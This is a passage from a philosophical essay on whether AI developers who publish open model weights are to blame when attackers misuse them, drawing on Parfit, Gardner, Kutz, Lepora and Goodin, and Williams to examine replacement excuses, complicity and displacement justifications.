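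This doesn't fully remove the difficulty, since the fifth rescuer's weight also helps to lift the miners. But he has something much better to do. Eggleston himself points out that participation could matter without being decisive. A's involvement may likewise be a reason against publishing, but one that a good enough purpose could outweigh.

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, then argues against the idea that the pair does the harm. He imagines that the *Journal of Over-Determination* has rejected his paper. The journal rejects any paper that either of its two reviewers dislikes, and both disliked his. Neither reviewer made a difference alone, and Petersson argues that the pair made no difference either. Each would have rejected the paper whatever the other did, so if they had not *both* rejected it, one of them still would have, and he would have been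 no better off.

Likewise, if A and B had not both published, one of them would have, and the attacks would have gone ahead. Parfit compares what happened with what would have happened if *neither* had published, and Petersson thinks people switch from one comparison to the other without noticing. The word "together" encourages this because it suggests accomplices, neither of whom would have acted without the other. If that had been true of A and B, their joint release would have made a difference.

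Petersson says that each shooter's act can still be wrong, and each can share responsibility for the result, because the act belongs to the kind of set that Parfit described. But he thinks we can't explain this by saying that the pair harmed somebody in the sense in which a single person does. So the hospital can still complain that A and B could together have prevented the attack, but it needs another explanation of why that makes A's own release wrong.

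### Parfit changes his mind

Parfit came to doubt that there was such a reason. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote of his appeal to groups, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." Like Christensen, he judges an act separately by the facts and by the evidence the agent had. Given all the facts, X and Y acted wrongly together, but neither acted wrongly individually. This is no more contradictory than saying that people who are each weak may be strong together. But only individuals can deserve blame, so the wrong that X and Y did together doesn't show that anybody is to blame.

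To judge whether X is to blame, Parfit now looks at what X believed and intended. If the two men shot by coincidence, each thought he was ending a life, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because doing so made the other more likely to shoot. The case is hardest if they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit then asks why they shot, since a motive such as shielding each other from responsibility for the death might deserve blame.

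In *Overdetermination and Obligation*, Victor Tadros also rejects Parfit's earlier view. He argues that in these cases the agents' intentions distinguish wrong acts from permissible ones, and also affect whether the agents are liable to be punished, to pay compensation, or to have defensive force used against them.

Intentions explain what the two shooters did wrong, since people who shoot a man usually want him dead. They are less useful for explaining what two AI companies did wrong when both would prefer that nobody be attacked. If wrongness depended entirely on an intention to harm, A and B might both be innocent.

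Another argument in Parfit's draft doesn't depend on bad intentions. He pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher up. A and B are in a flat valley, where moving alone can't take either of them higher or lower, but moving together could take both higher. So if there is the slightest chance that B will hold back, A should hold back too, because this can't make things worse and may make them better.

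Holding back alone usually leaves the public somewhat worse off, and Parfit says this changes the problem. Suppose the public would be 120 units better off if neither company published than if both did, as in the earlier example with 5 units of benefit a month. Suppose also that it would be 5 units worse off if only one published than if both did, because some people would miss the other model. A should then hold back if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that B will. But if A is certain that B will publish, this argument gives A no reason to hold back, and we can criticise only its motives.

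### How A and B became immovable

Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, thinks there is something else to criticise. In his main example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and another 100 downstream live by fishing. Waste from either factory alone would kill all the fish. If only one factory produces cleanly, it can't compete and goes out of business. So 200 people keep their livelihoods if both factories pollute, 100 if only one does, and all 300 if neither does. Each owner would pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and each knows this about the other.

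Given that Ben will pollute, Ann saves more livelihoods by polluting too, and the same is true of Ben given what Ann will do. Pinkert agrees that a consequentialist can't call either act wrong. But he thinks that when people who know all the facts needlessly produce a worse result than they could have, at least one of them must be morally objectionable in some way. He objects that Ann would pollute even if Ben didn't. In his view, people ought to do what is best in the actual situation and also be people who *would* do what is best if others acted differently.

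Kagan suggested that people rarely know they can't make a difference. Pinkert disagrees, and gives the example of a rich warlord who arms child soldiers. Over a wide range of prices, the warlord buys roughly as many weapons as he has children to carry them, so his suppliers can know that if one of them stops selling, the others will make the sales.

Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, object that Pinkert's two demands can conflict. Someone might have to kill one child to save nineteen others, and doing so might harden him so much that he would behave badly in many other situations. They would rather ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. Ann can say that her stubbornness did no harm because Ben was already determined to pollute. But if Ben says the same about Ann, they are arguing in a circle, because each excuse depends on the other.

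The dates of AI companies' decisions may help show whether one company can excuse its decision by pointing to the other's. If B committed in January to publishing, before A had decided anything, B can't excuse that commitment by pointing to one that A made in February. B could reply that it had expected A to publish because A wanted customers. That isn't circular, but it means that A had its own reason for publishing, so A can't then say that it published only because of B. If each company really would publish only because it expects the other to, a conversation between them might be enough to stop them both.

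Robert Goodin reaches a similar conclusion in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). If other people won't play their necessary part in something you all ought to do together, their unwillingness excuses you as long as you were genuinely willing to play yours. But people who are all unwilling can't excuse one another.

B might say that it is willing but that competition makes it unable to stop. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, imagines a selfish man called Bill who says he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. Bill is perfectly able to stop, so he is still required to. If the whole human race queued up behind him with the same story, each person would get the same answer. An industry full of reluctant companies is therefore no better excused than one reluctant company. (A company that would go bankrupt if it held back has a more serious excuse, but that excuse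 is about cost.)

### Two buttons and two doctors

*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) describes a chemical leak that is about to cause an explosion. Two workers in separate rooms can prevent it, but only if both press their buttons at the same time, and they have no time to talk. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Holding back a dangerous model is like pressing one of these buttons, because it protects people only if the other developer does it too.

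Sartorio thinks that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, because pressing one button would have achieved nothing. Similarly, someone who doesn't swim out to a drowning child hasn't caused the child's death if sharks would have stopped him on the way. But she thinks both workers are responsible for the explosion, because otherwise each would escape responsibility because of the other's wrong. In her view, their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each of them is responsible for that joint failure.

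The hospital might use this argument against B, whose model its attacker never used. B's release didn't cause that attack, but B is partly responsible for the companies' joint failure to hold back. The argument is weaker here than in the plant case. Sartorio needs a joint cause there because neither worker's failure was a cause by itself, but A's release clearly was. She also says that someone who shoots at his enemy and misses isn't responsible for the death if a sniper kills the enemy at the same moment. B's relation to the attack on the hospital is rather like that man's relation to the death.

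In another version of the case, a machine is supposed to press the second button, but the button gets stuck. Sartorio thinks the one remaining worker is then responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. On Sartorio's view, A can't treat B as a stuck button, however certain B's release is, because the people who run B could decide differently.

Parfit's draft casts some doubt on whether this should matter. In one example, a torturer offers his nephew a turn at a button that very slightly increases the pain of many victims, whose machines are already half primed. Parfit can't see why it would matter morally whether other torturers or a flash of lightning had primed the machines. The nephew does add a little pain, so his case isn't one of full replacement. The soldier Betty is also responsible for the avalanche she caused, although erosion would have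 caused one at the same moment. Both examples suggest that when A's own weights did the damage, the hospital can blame A without first showing that B was a wrongdoer too.

Estlund gives a medical version of the mutual excuse. A patient will die painlessly unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch then stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. It seems wrong to leave the patient to die, yet neither doctor seems to have done wrong, because Slice shouldn't cut if nobody is going to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch if nobody cuts.

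Estlund accepts this, and proposes a kind of moral requirement that isn't any particular agent's obligation. Slice must cut if Patch is going to stitch, Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and it ought to be the case that both do. Similarly, each company must hold back if the other does, and it ought to be the case that both hold back. When both publish, neither has broken its conditional duty, but something has still gone morally wrong.

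This describes the hospital's complaint quite well but doesn't identify anyone the hospital can direct it at. Slice's excuse is also much better than A's. If Slice operates without Patch, he makes the patient's death far worse, so Patch's absence gives him a strong reason not to operate. If A holds back and B doesn't, A's restraint may not help the victims, but it doesn't harm them.

### What A should offer B

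Unlike the workers at the plant, A and B usually have months to talk. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone who does the best he can, given what others are doing, may still fail to do what he ought. He should ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to do it if he can. So if B would respond to an approach from A, A can't take B's release as given.

Suppose A tells journalists that it would stop if B did, and B says the same about A. Oliver Black points out in *Two Theories of Agreement* (2007) that if two parties each promise to act only on condition that the other does, both keep their promises when neither acts. A and B can therefore both publish their weights on schedule without breaking their word.

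Parfit had described a kind of promise that avoids this. Each company promises to hold back on condition that the others make *the same promise*. Once they have all promised, they are all bound. O'Neill's *Two-Party Agreements as Circular Sets* (2018) analyses ordinary agreements between two people in much the same way. Black prefers a simpler account, in which one person makes an offer and the other accepts it.

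To turn "We would stop if they did" into an offer that B can accept, A would have to put it to B, say which models it covers and for how long, suggest how each company could check on the other, and wait for an answer before publishing. Nobody can take back published weights, so an offer made after a release can't cover the model already released.

If there is a fair chance that B would accept, there seems to be no good reason to excuse A from asking. In the earlier full-replacement example, holding back without contacting B prevents none of the 240 units of harm. An offer with a 10 percent chance of success would prevent 24 units on average and take very little effort. A could also hold back for a month and announce that it will continue for as long as B does the same. If B publishes anyway, A will have lost some customers, but the delay will not have harmed the victims.

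A might object that B would refuse to talk. Pinkert notes that his factory problem can reappear at this stage, because if each owner knows that the other won't cooperate, and starting a discussion has some downside, neither has a reason to start one. But A is unlikely to know that B would refuse unless it has tried talking to B.

A larger number of companies is a more serious obstacle. Ten laboratories need a unanimous agreement, since one release is enough for the attackers. If each of the other nine had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting A's offer, the chance that all nine would accept would be about 13 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be about 0.2 percent. Parfit also expected unanimity to be hard to reach in large groups. He thought it was often easier to change people's situation, for example with penalties, than to change the people themselves, though he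 added that this is difficult between nations because no government has authority over them. A law could bind all ten laboratories without needing each one's agreement, at least if they were in one country. If A says it would stop if the others did, but lobbies against a law that would stop them all, it needs to explain what else is wrong with the law.

If B turns down a serious offer from A, B's refusal excuses A, by Goodin's standard, for their failure to prevent the attacks together, because A was willing to hold back and B wasn't. The hospital can still say that A's weights did the damage, and A may owe it something for that. A's excuse also lasts only as long as B's refusal. If B changes its mind next year, A has to be ready to keep its next model private, and if it isn't, it was probably never willing to hold back.

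## Complicity in what users do with the weights

If B refuses A's offer to hold back together, A can blame B for the failure of the plan. But M still used A's weights to shut down the hospital. Since M did this, the hospital's complaint against A has to be that A helped M, which is usually called complicity. M is the principal, who commits the wrong, and A may be an accomplice, who contributes to M's committing it.

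### Helping, joining in and being careless

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin, gives a detailed account of complicity. Their précis of the book defines it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who rob a bank together, including the lookout and the driver, are all principals rather than secondary contributors, and each bears full responsibility for the robbery. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past is not complicit in it, because he contributes nothing to it.

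Profiting from a wrong afterwards is different from contributing to it. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, mentions multinational companies that earn more because a country built its infrastructure with slave labour. He thinks this is arguably wrong and can be called complicity in a loose sense, but the companies did not help to bring the slavery about. A review of Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* rejects the idea of complicity "after the fact" as a lawyer's confusion. If A sold the hospital a security service after the attack, the hospital might find this distasteful, but the sale would not make A an accomplice. But if A left the weights on its website after hearing about the attack, it might be contributing to a later one.

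Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require a second wrongdoer. If A's model gave well-meaning users bad advice about medicines because nobody at A had checked it, A would be negligent but not complicit, because it wouldn't have helped anyone else do wrong. Negligence and complicity overlap when someone carelessly makes it easy for others to do wrong.

A's case is in this overlap. A knows that some people will misuse the model, but it doesn't know who they are and doesn't want them to. A is more like a pharmacist who sells rat poison to the public, knowing only that one of his customers over a long career might turn out to be a murderer. A pharmacist who sells poison to a customer who has just threatened to kill his wife, by contrast, knows whom he is helping. But A's product may be much more dangerous than rat poison, and A keeps no record of who uses it.

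According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, people are complicit if they contributed to a wrong and knew or should have known that they were doing so. A probably meets this low standard, but that doesn't settle how much A is to blame or whether it had a good enough reason to publish.

### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied planes carrying about 8,000 airmen set fire to Dresden and killed up to 25,000 people. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the raid in *Complicity* (2000). He thinks it was inhumane and had no strategic value, though its strategic value is disputed. The firestorm would not have been noticeably different with one fewer crew, so each airman could tell the survivors that they would have suffered just as much without him.

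Kutz thinks the airmen are still accountable because of what they set out to do together. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which a person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. He is accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference" he makes.

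The principle relies on participatory intentions, which are intentions to do one's part in something a group does together. In Kutz's example, one friend buys the wine for a picnic and the other buys the cheese. The plan to have a picnic explains both purchases, and afterwards each friend can say "we had a picnic". In the same sense, an airman can say "we bombed Dresden", even if his own bombs fell on streets already burning.

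If this principle applied to A, it would defeat the replacement excuse, since an airman still takes part even if another crew would have taken his place. But it applies only if A and M are doing something together, and they aren't. A has never heard of M, M doesn't care where the weights came from, and neither could sensibly describe shutting down the hospital as something they did together.

Kutz doesn't claim otherwise. He separately discusses what he calls facilitation, which is aiding another's wrong without intending to promote it. In the chapter *Problematic Accountability*, he also grants that the usual basis for his principle is missing when harm comes from many people who aren't acting together, such as polluters. Lepora and Goodin complain that his approach blurs the difference between participating in a wrong and contributing to it without participating, as A does.

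A might still be taking part in something larger than its own release. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a big company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims, but he keeps working with it, and Kutz thinks this makes him complicit. In another of Kutz's examples, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university lab on a technology that the Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

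These cases fit A's employees quite well. An engineer who prepares the weights for publication takes part in A's release. If the release is wrong, she can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have uploaded the files.

They apply less well to A as a member of the AI industry. Open-weight developers compete with one another, and each publishes for its own reasons. Some may also campaign together for open models, and A may be proud to belong to that movement. But the movement aims to let people use models freely, and nobody in it is trying to get hospitals attacked, whereas a company that makes land mines intends to make them. A could share accountability for something the movement does together, such as defeating a law against dangerous releases, but that wouldn't by itself mean A shares accountability for what M did.

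### An intention that does nothing

Petersson, who doubted that a pair of companies can do harm that neither of them does, also doubts that Kutz can explain complicity without causation. He thinks Kutz infers too quickly that an airman who made no difference wasn't a cause. An act can help to cause a harm that would have happened without it, as in the case of the two assassins. So the airmen may be accountable because they helped to cause the fire.

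Petersson adapts a television sketch about a blind young neo-Nazi whose mother secretly replaces the swastikas on his clothes with harmless symbols. In Petersson's version, the son joins a march, intending to do his part, and the march stirs up some violence, but less than it would have without the harmless symbols in the crowd. Petersson says we should blame the son for trying, but not for the violence.

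Jensen (2020) argues, in a debate about soldiers, that intending to take part isn't enough to make someone liable if the intention has no causal effect. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, finds that the leading theories based on intentions give no compelling reason to hold participants responsible for one another's acts.

Petersson also points out that intentions are missing in many cases where we want to blame people. Fishermen can destroy a stock of cod even though they share no project and one trawler fewer would not have saved it. If people who made no difference were not causes, then without a shared intention nobody would be responsible for the loss. A and B are in much the same position. The hospital is therefore better off relying on what A's weights did than on what A intended.

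### Gardner on accomplices

Gardner bases his account of complicity on causation alone. He begins with the truism that each person answers for his own actions. A's actions include contributing to M's, so A answers for that contribution, while M answers for the attack itself.

Gardner then distinguishes two ways of contributing to a harm. In his view, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs *through* principals. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer, and the parent contributes through the poisoner's act. Likewise, someone who pays a hitman causes his enemy's death, but only the hitman kills him.

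Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks the distinction between killing and getting someone killed is mostly a matter of words. If one person pays another to tell a lie, only the second has lied, but the first has done something morally equivalent. Whether or not this is right, A has to answer for contributing to the attack.

Help that the principal didn't need is a harder case for Gardner's account. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar who could and would have got into the house without them. The tools helped, so the lender contributed to this burglary, but he did not increase the number of burglaries. One reply is that help is often decisive, and that this risk justifies a general rule against helping, even when the help proves unnecessary. Gardner accepts this reply, which resembles the earlier calculation with q and d, but he thinks there is a deeper answer. He explains it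 using the example of an arms dealer who says "If I don't do it, somebody else will."

Suppose the dealer is right that this year's arms sales would hardly change if he left the trade today. Gardner thinks he still shouldn't judge his trade only by its effect on the total. The dealer has to justify the sales he makes himself, just as his rivals would have had to justify any they made in his place. By staying in the trade, he has added his own sales and prevented some of theirs, and he can't simply treat the two as cancelling out.

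Gardner holds that people can *justify* an act only by reasons they actually acted on. The arms dealer can therefore justify his sales by the rivals' sales he prevented only if he dealt in arms in order to prevent them, and he obviously didn't.

The same goes for the lender of the tools. His loan led to a burglary that he helped with and prevented one that he would have had nothing to do with. To cite the prevented burglary in his defence, he has to explain what part preventing it played in his decision.

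### The test applied to A

By releasing its weights, A assisted an attack that M made with them and prevented one that M would have made with B's. A published to win customers or help researchers, not to keep M from using B's model, so by Gardner's test it can't use the attack it prevented to justify the one it assisted. It has to defend its contribution some other way, perhaps by the benefits of the release, which were among its reasons for publishing.

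The test is harder to apply to the careful developer described earlier, which published only after finding that holding back would protect nobody. B's plans affected the developer's decision, but the developer wasn't trying to prevent B's release. Gardner sometimes requires only that people paid attention to the facts they now rely on, and this developer did. For the arms dealer, he requires that the aim was to prevent the rivals' sales, and the careful developer also fails that standard. The weaker requirement seems fairer to a developer that was willing to hold back.

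Even the right aim wouldn't do much for A in a full-replacement case. Gardner says it also matters how much wrongdoing there is on each side and how bad it is. He imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless their captive tortures one, and he takes it that the captive should give in. A would only be exchanging one attack for another just as bad, which is hardly a reason to publish. (A developer that releases a safer model to keep a worse one from spreading has a better argument.)

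Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, objects that adding and subtracting, in Gardner's sense, is too easy. If I give a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one, I have subtracted a murder by a man in green and added one by a man in red, yet I have contributed nothing to the killing. This is a good objection to Gardner, but it doesn't help A, because M used A's weights to carry out the attack. They would be more like the shirt if M had downloaded them but never opened them and used only B's.

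Kutz might not excuse a supplier even then. He thinks it is enough that help *could* have made a difference, as with a spare set of tools that a burglar carries in case his own break. His main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation after the attacks of September 2001. The abuse might well have gone ahead without the lawyers, but he holds them complicit because they encouraged it and gave it legal cover. The common element in all his cases, though, is the accomplice's attitude towards the principal's act. A didn't encourage M, so it's doubtful that Kutz's view covers A.

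A consequentialist would object that Gardner's test depends on the developer's motives. If two developers in identical circumstances release identical models, one to keep customers away from B's model and the other for money, their victims fare equally badly. Yet by Gardner's test, only the first may cite the attacks its release displaced. The consequentialist agrees that motives reveal something about the people who run a company, and perhaps about what they will do next, but denies that motives can make one of two identical releases right and the other wrong. When A was deciding whether to publish, B's plans were evidence about the results, whether or not anyone at A cared.

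Gardner replies that strict consequentialists lose sight of each person's special relation to his own acts. But a consequentialist can agree that A must answer for its release, and then defend the release by pointing to the results. The consequentialist seems to have the better argument about whether A should have held back. Gardner's test is more convincing about blame, at least if B's plans had nothing to do with why A published.

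### Scoring the release

Gardner tells us that A has something to answer for, but not how much. Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity depend on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much he contributed or might have contributed, and how far he shares the principal's purpose. The summary of their book puts these together as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

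| Factor | A's release |
|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | High for an attack on a hospital, higher still for a biological weapon |
| Responsibility for contributing | Fairly high: A acted freely and knew the risk, but not the people or the targets |
| Extent of contribution | Anything from nothing to a great deal, depending partly on B |
| Shared purpose | None |

Responsibility depends on whether one acts voluntarily, knows one is contributing, and knows that what one contributes to is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame, because he has no real choice. A did have a choice, even if holding back would have put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

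Since A doesn't want anyone attacked, the second half of the formula is zero. The first half can still be above zero, so A can deserve some blame without sharing M's purpose. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and A scores 0.5 for responsibility, 1 for badness and 0.2 for contribution. Its blame is then 0.1. A developer with the same scores that published because it wanted hospitals attacked would have a blame of 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the formula weighs purpose.

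The extent of A's contribution is the hardest factor to score. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if every realistic way the wrong could have happened requires it, and *potentially* essential if only some of them do. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit a man's heart simultaneously, each marksman's contribution is also potentially essential, because the man's death would have depended on that marksman's shot if the other three guns had jammed.

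They measure how central a contribution is by weighting each way the wrong might happen by its probability and finding the share in which the contribution is necessary. If B has an 80 percent chance of publishing at the same time as A, M needs A's release in only the remaining 20 percent of cases, so A's centrality is 0.2, as in the example. In a full-replacement case, it is zero.

But one can also count the ways differently. M might attack with A's weights or with B's, and an attack with A's weights requires A's release even if B's is certain. If 30 percent of attackers would choose A's model, A's centrality is 0.3 even in a full-replacement case. Lepora and Goodin's wording leaves room for this reading, but they explain a potentially essential contribution as one that would make a difference in some suitably nearby possible situation, which favours the reading that gives A a score of zero.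 On that reading, A's excuse works within their theory when B's release is certain, and weakens as the realistic chance that B will back out grows.

They also insist on judging a contribution by what one could have expected at the time. A can't lower its score afterwards by showing that B unexpectedly published the same afternoon, or that M happened to pick B's model. Nor does A's score rise if B was practically certain to publish but then went bankrupt.

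Two other features of the release affect the score in opposite directions. After A uploads the weights, M still has to find the model, strip out its safeguards, pick a target and succeed in the attack. Lepora and Goodin think this kind of distance between a contribution and the wrong reduces responsibility, since it makes the wrong less certain. But they also treat an irreversible contribution as more serious, and A can never withdraw its weights.

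A high score wouldn't prove that A should have kept the model private. One of the book's main cases is the humanitarian organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by people who had taken part in the genocide. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A could justify its release this way, by pointing to the benefits for research and defence, if no comparable open model were on its way. This argument is harder to make in a full-replacement case, because B's release would have done most of the same good.

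### M's free choice

A could try to avoid this discussion by saying that M freely chose to attack the hospital, and that he alone is responsible. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, notes that Anglo-American criminal law has a doctrine like this, under which another person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between an earlier act and its bad result. He argues that morality has no such rule.

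His main example borrows characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge, and Omar does. In another version, Stringer himself shoots Mouzone, again with an 80 percent chance of killing him.

Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions. Stringer directly controls only the movement of his tongue in one case and his finger in the other. He doesn't control what follows, but it happens in the way he intended and foresaw. If that makes him responsible for what a bullet does, Blomberg sees no reason why it shouldn't make him responsible for what Omar does. Omar is fully to blame as well, so A can't clear itself merely by showing that M is guilty.

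Some legal theorists, including Sanford Kadish, have held that nobody can strictly cause another person's free act, only influence it, because the other person could always have decided against it. Bazargan-Forward rejects this as bad metaphysics. He imagines someone who wants an enemy dead and either asks a friend who is 60 percent likely to do the killing or builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. He thinks that person is liable on the same basis in both cases. Gardner adds that a hitman may change his mind after taking the money, just as the wind may change after somebody throws a ball.

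Stringer and the man with the machine both want somebody dead, so they are much worse than A. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's wrong can also be responsible for it, but less than fully to blame. That describes A better, if A saw a serious risk and published the weights without a good enough reason.

Relying on M's freedom is also in tension with the replacement excuse. To claim that B's release would have led to the same harm, A has to be confident about what M would have done with B's weights. The two claims are consistent, because free choices can be predictable. But if A can predict what M would have done with B's weights, it can hardly claim to be surprised by how he used A's.

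### What precautions change

If A tested its model carefully, found nothing dangerous, and M then discovered an ability nobody had expected, A contributed to the attack but is probably not to blame for it. If the tests showed that the model could break into computers, A can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of M. Lepora and Goodin's standard covers what people *should* have known as well as what they knew, so a developer gains nothing by not testing. Testing lowers A's blame only if A was prepared to keep the weights private if the results were bad.

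Warning users is of limited help. A warning label on a ladder protects the manufacturer because the person who reads it is the person who might fall. M can read A's warning, but the hospital, which is in danger, never sees it. A does more good by warning the makers of vulnerable software some weeks before the release, so they have time to fix it.

A licence that forbids attacks is some evidence that A doesn't share M's purpose. It also makes clear that M isn't acting on A's behalf. Bazargan-Forward thinks that a person can be liable for what someone else does, even without causing it, if she authorised him to act for her. In his example, hundreds of criminals give far more money than is needed to hire an assassin, and even those whose money isn't spent are liable for the murder. A hasn't authorised anyone to attack a hospital, but the licence doesn't reduce A's contribution, because M ignores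 it.

A's own description of what it is doing may not be reliable either. Pauer-Studer observes that people facing blame tend to describe their work favourably, and that organisations make it easy for them to play down their part. She proposes asking whether their description fits the practices they take part in. A developer that forbids hacking in its licence would have trouble passing this test if it also advertised the model's skill at hacking and knew that simple techniques remove the safeguards.

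A also learns more with each release. Once it has heard from the hospital, A knows what people like M do with its models, so it will have much less of an excuse if it publishes the next one on the same terms.

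## Releasing a model to keep a worse one from taking its place

When A prepares its next model, someone at the company may suggest a better defence than "B would have published anyway." They may argue that B's model is more dangerous than A's and that people will use it if A doesn't publish, so A should publish to protect the people B's model would hurt.

This is a displacement justification, in which A's release improves the outcome, whereas in the replacement excuse it changes nothing. Suppose, as before, that misusers of A's model do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, and that misusers of B's would do 15. If B is certain to publish on the same day, and A's model completely displaces B's, A's release cuts the harm from 360 units to 240. But A can't take credit for preventing 120 units of harm and also say that its release made no difference.

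A might try to keep both defences by saying that it doesn't know how dangerous B's model will be, only that it will be at least as dangerous as A's, so publishing will at worst change nothing. This is consistent, but "at worst" is true only if B is certain to publish and will be on time. Otherwise, the worst outcome is that A equips M when there was no worse model to displace.

### George and the keener rival

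The best-known example of this justification comes from Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the job will instead go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

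The older man has given George the replacement excuse and then a displacement justification. The two are compatible because the excuse is about whether the laboratory will exist, which doesn't depend on George, and the justification is about how much it will get done, which will probably be more without him.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will say that George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, if George turned the job down, he would be responsible for his rival's more zealous research. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

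Williams's other objection is about integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a cause or a hatred of cruelty. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among everybody's, and tells him to set it aside if the total comes out against it. That total depends largely on other people's plans, in this case on how keen the rival is. Williams thinks it absurd to expect George to drop a conviction he has built his life on because somebody else's plans have changed the total. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of course notes, gives a simpler example. The lecturer is committed to looking after his own son, who isn't the neediest child in the world. If he gave every child's needs equal weight, he wouldn't have that commitment.

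The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that "integrity" here means wholeness more than honesty. A company doesn't have a life to build around a conviction, so it is hard to see how A could have integrity in this sense. An engineer who joined A to make AI safer is much more like George. Williams's argument gives her a reason to refuse to work on a dangerous release, even if her replacement would test the model less carefully. But if nobody at A has scruples about the release, the argument doesn't show that the release is wrong, just as George's rival could take the job without losing integrity.

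### Jim and the charge of squeamishness

In Williams's story, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and the captives and other villagers beg him to do it. Williams thinks Jim probably should, so he isn't claiming that integrity always outweighs consequences. He objects that utilitarians find such decisions too easy and leave out the difference between what I do and what someone else does.

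A critic may say that refusing is self-indulgent, much as Glover thought Jim would be putting his own clean hands ahead of other people's lives. Williams replies that a critic who says this is only inviting us to look at our feelings as a utilitarian would, and has given no new argument. If Jim has already decided he ought to shoot, he can treat his horror as an unpleasant feeling and discount it. But his horror may express his belief that shooting the man is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

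A better reply is that commitments need defending. Utilitarians will tell George to ask whether his commitments are worth having, Pomona College notes, and they believe only consequences can answer that. This has some force even for non-utilitarians, since people can also build their lives around cruel causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection, that people can be impartial in the ordinary way, by asking "How would you like it?", without giving up their own point of view. A's engineer can ask this about the people B's model would hurt. If she is confident that her refusal will leave them much worse off, she can't fully justify it to them by appealing to her own convictions.

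A can rarely be as confident as Jim. He can see the captives, and the man he shoots would have died anyway. If A publishes before B, some of the people attackers hurt in the meantime might otherwise never have been hurt, and they gain nothing from being spared B's model. A's position is closer to George's, because the benefit of George taking the job also depends on a guess about what a rival would have done, and nobody can identify the people who would be saved.

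Williams also considers whether George would set a bad precedent by taking the job. He thinks a bad precedent always depends on some confusion. If George is right to take the job, anyone in the same circumstances would be right to do the same, and anyone who follows him in different circumstances has misread his example. But confused people still do harm, so the effect counts where it is real. Williams doubts that George is well known enough for the effect to matter, but a leading AI company is well known enough.

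### A job has only one holder

George keeps his rival out of the job by taking it, but B can still publish its model after A does. A's release displaces B's only if B drops its plans or the people who would have used B's model use A's instead, rather than both.

If B publishes too, A's safer model reduces harm only by attracting people whose use of B's model would have been harmful. If B's model is better at hacking, an attacker will choose it no matter how many law-abiding companies choose A's. If A makes its own model just as good at hacking to attract him, it is no longer offering a safer one. So A's release can do little about the most determined attackers unless it stops B from publishing. It can do more about the harm B's model would cause in ordinary use, such as insecure software written for honest customers.

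Some misusers will take whatever model is popular. If one in ten of B's misusers switched to A's model, publishing it would prevent 12 of the 120 units of harm. But A's release may also equip people who couldn't have used B's model, perhaps because it needs more expensive computers. If these newcomers do half a unit of harm a month, they cancel the whole gain.

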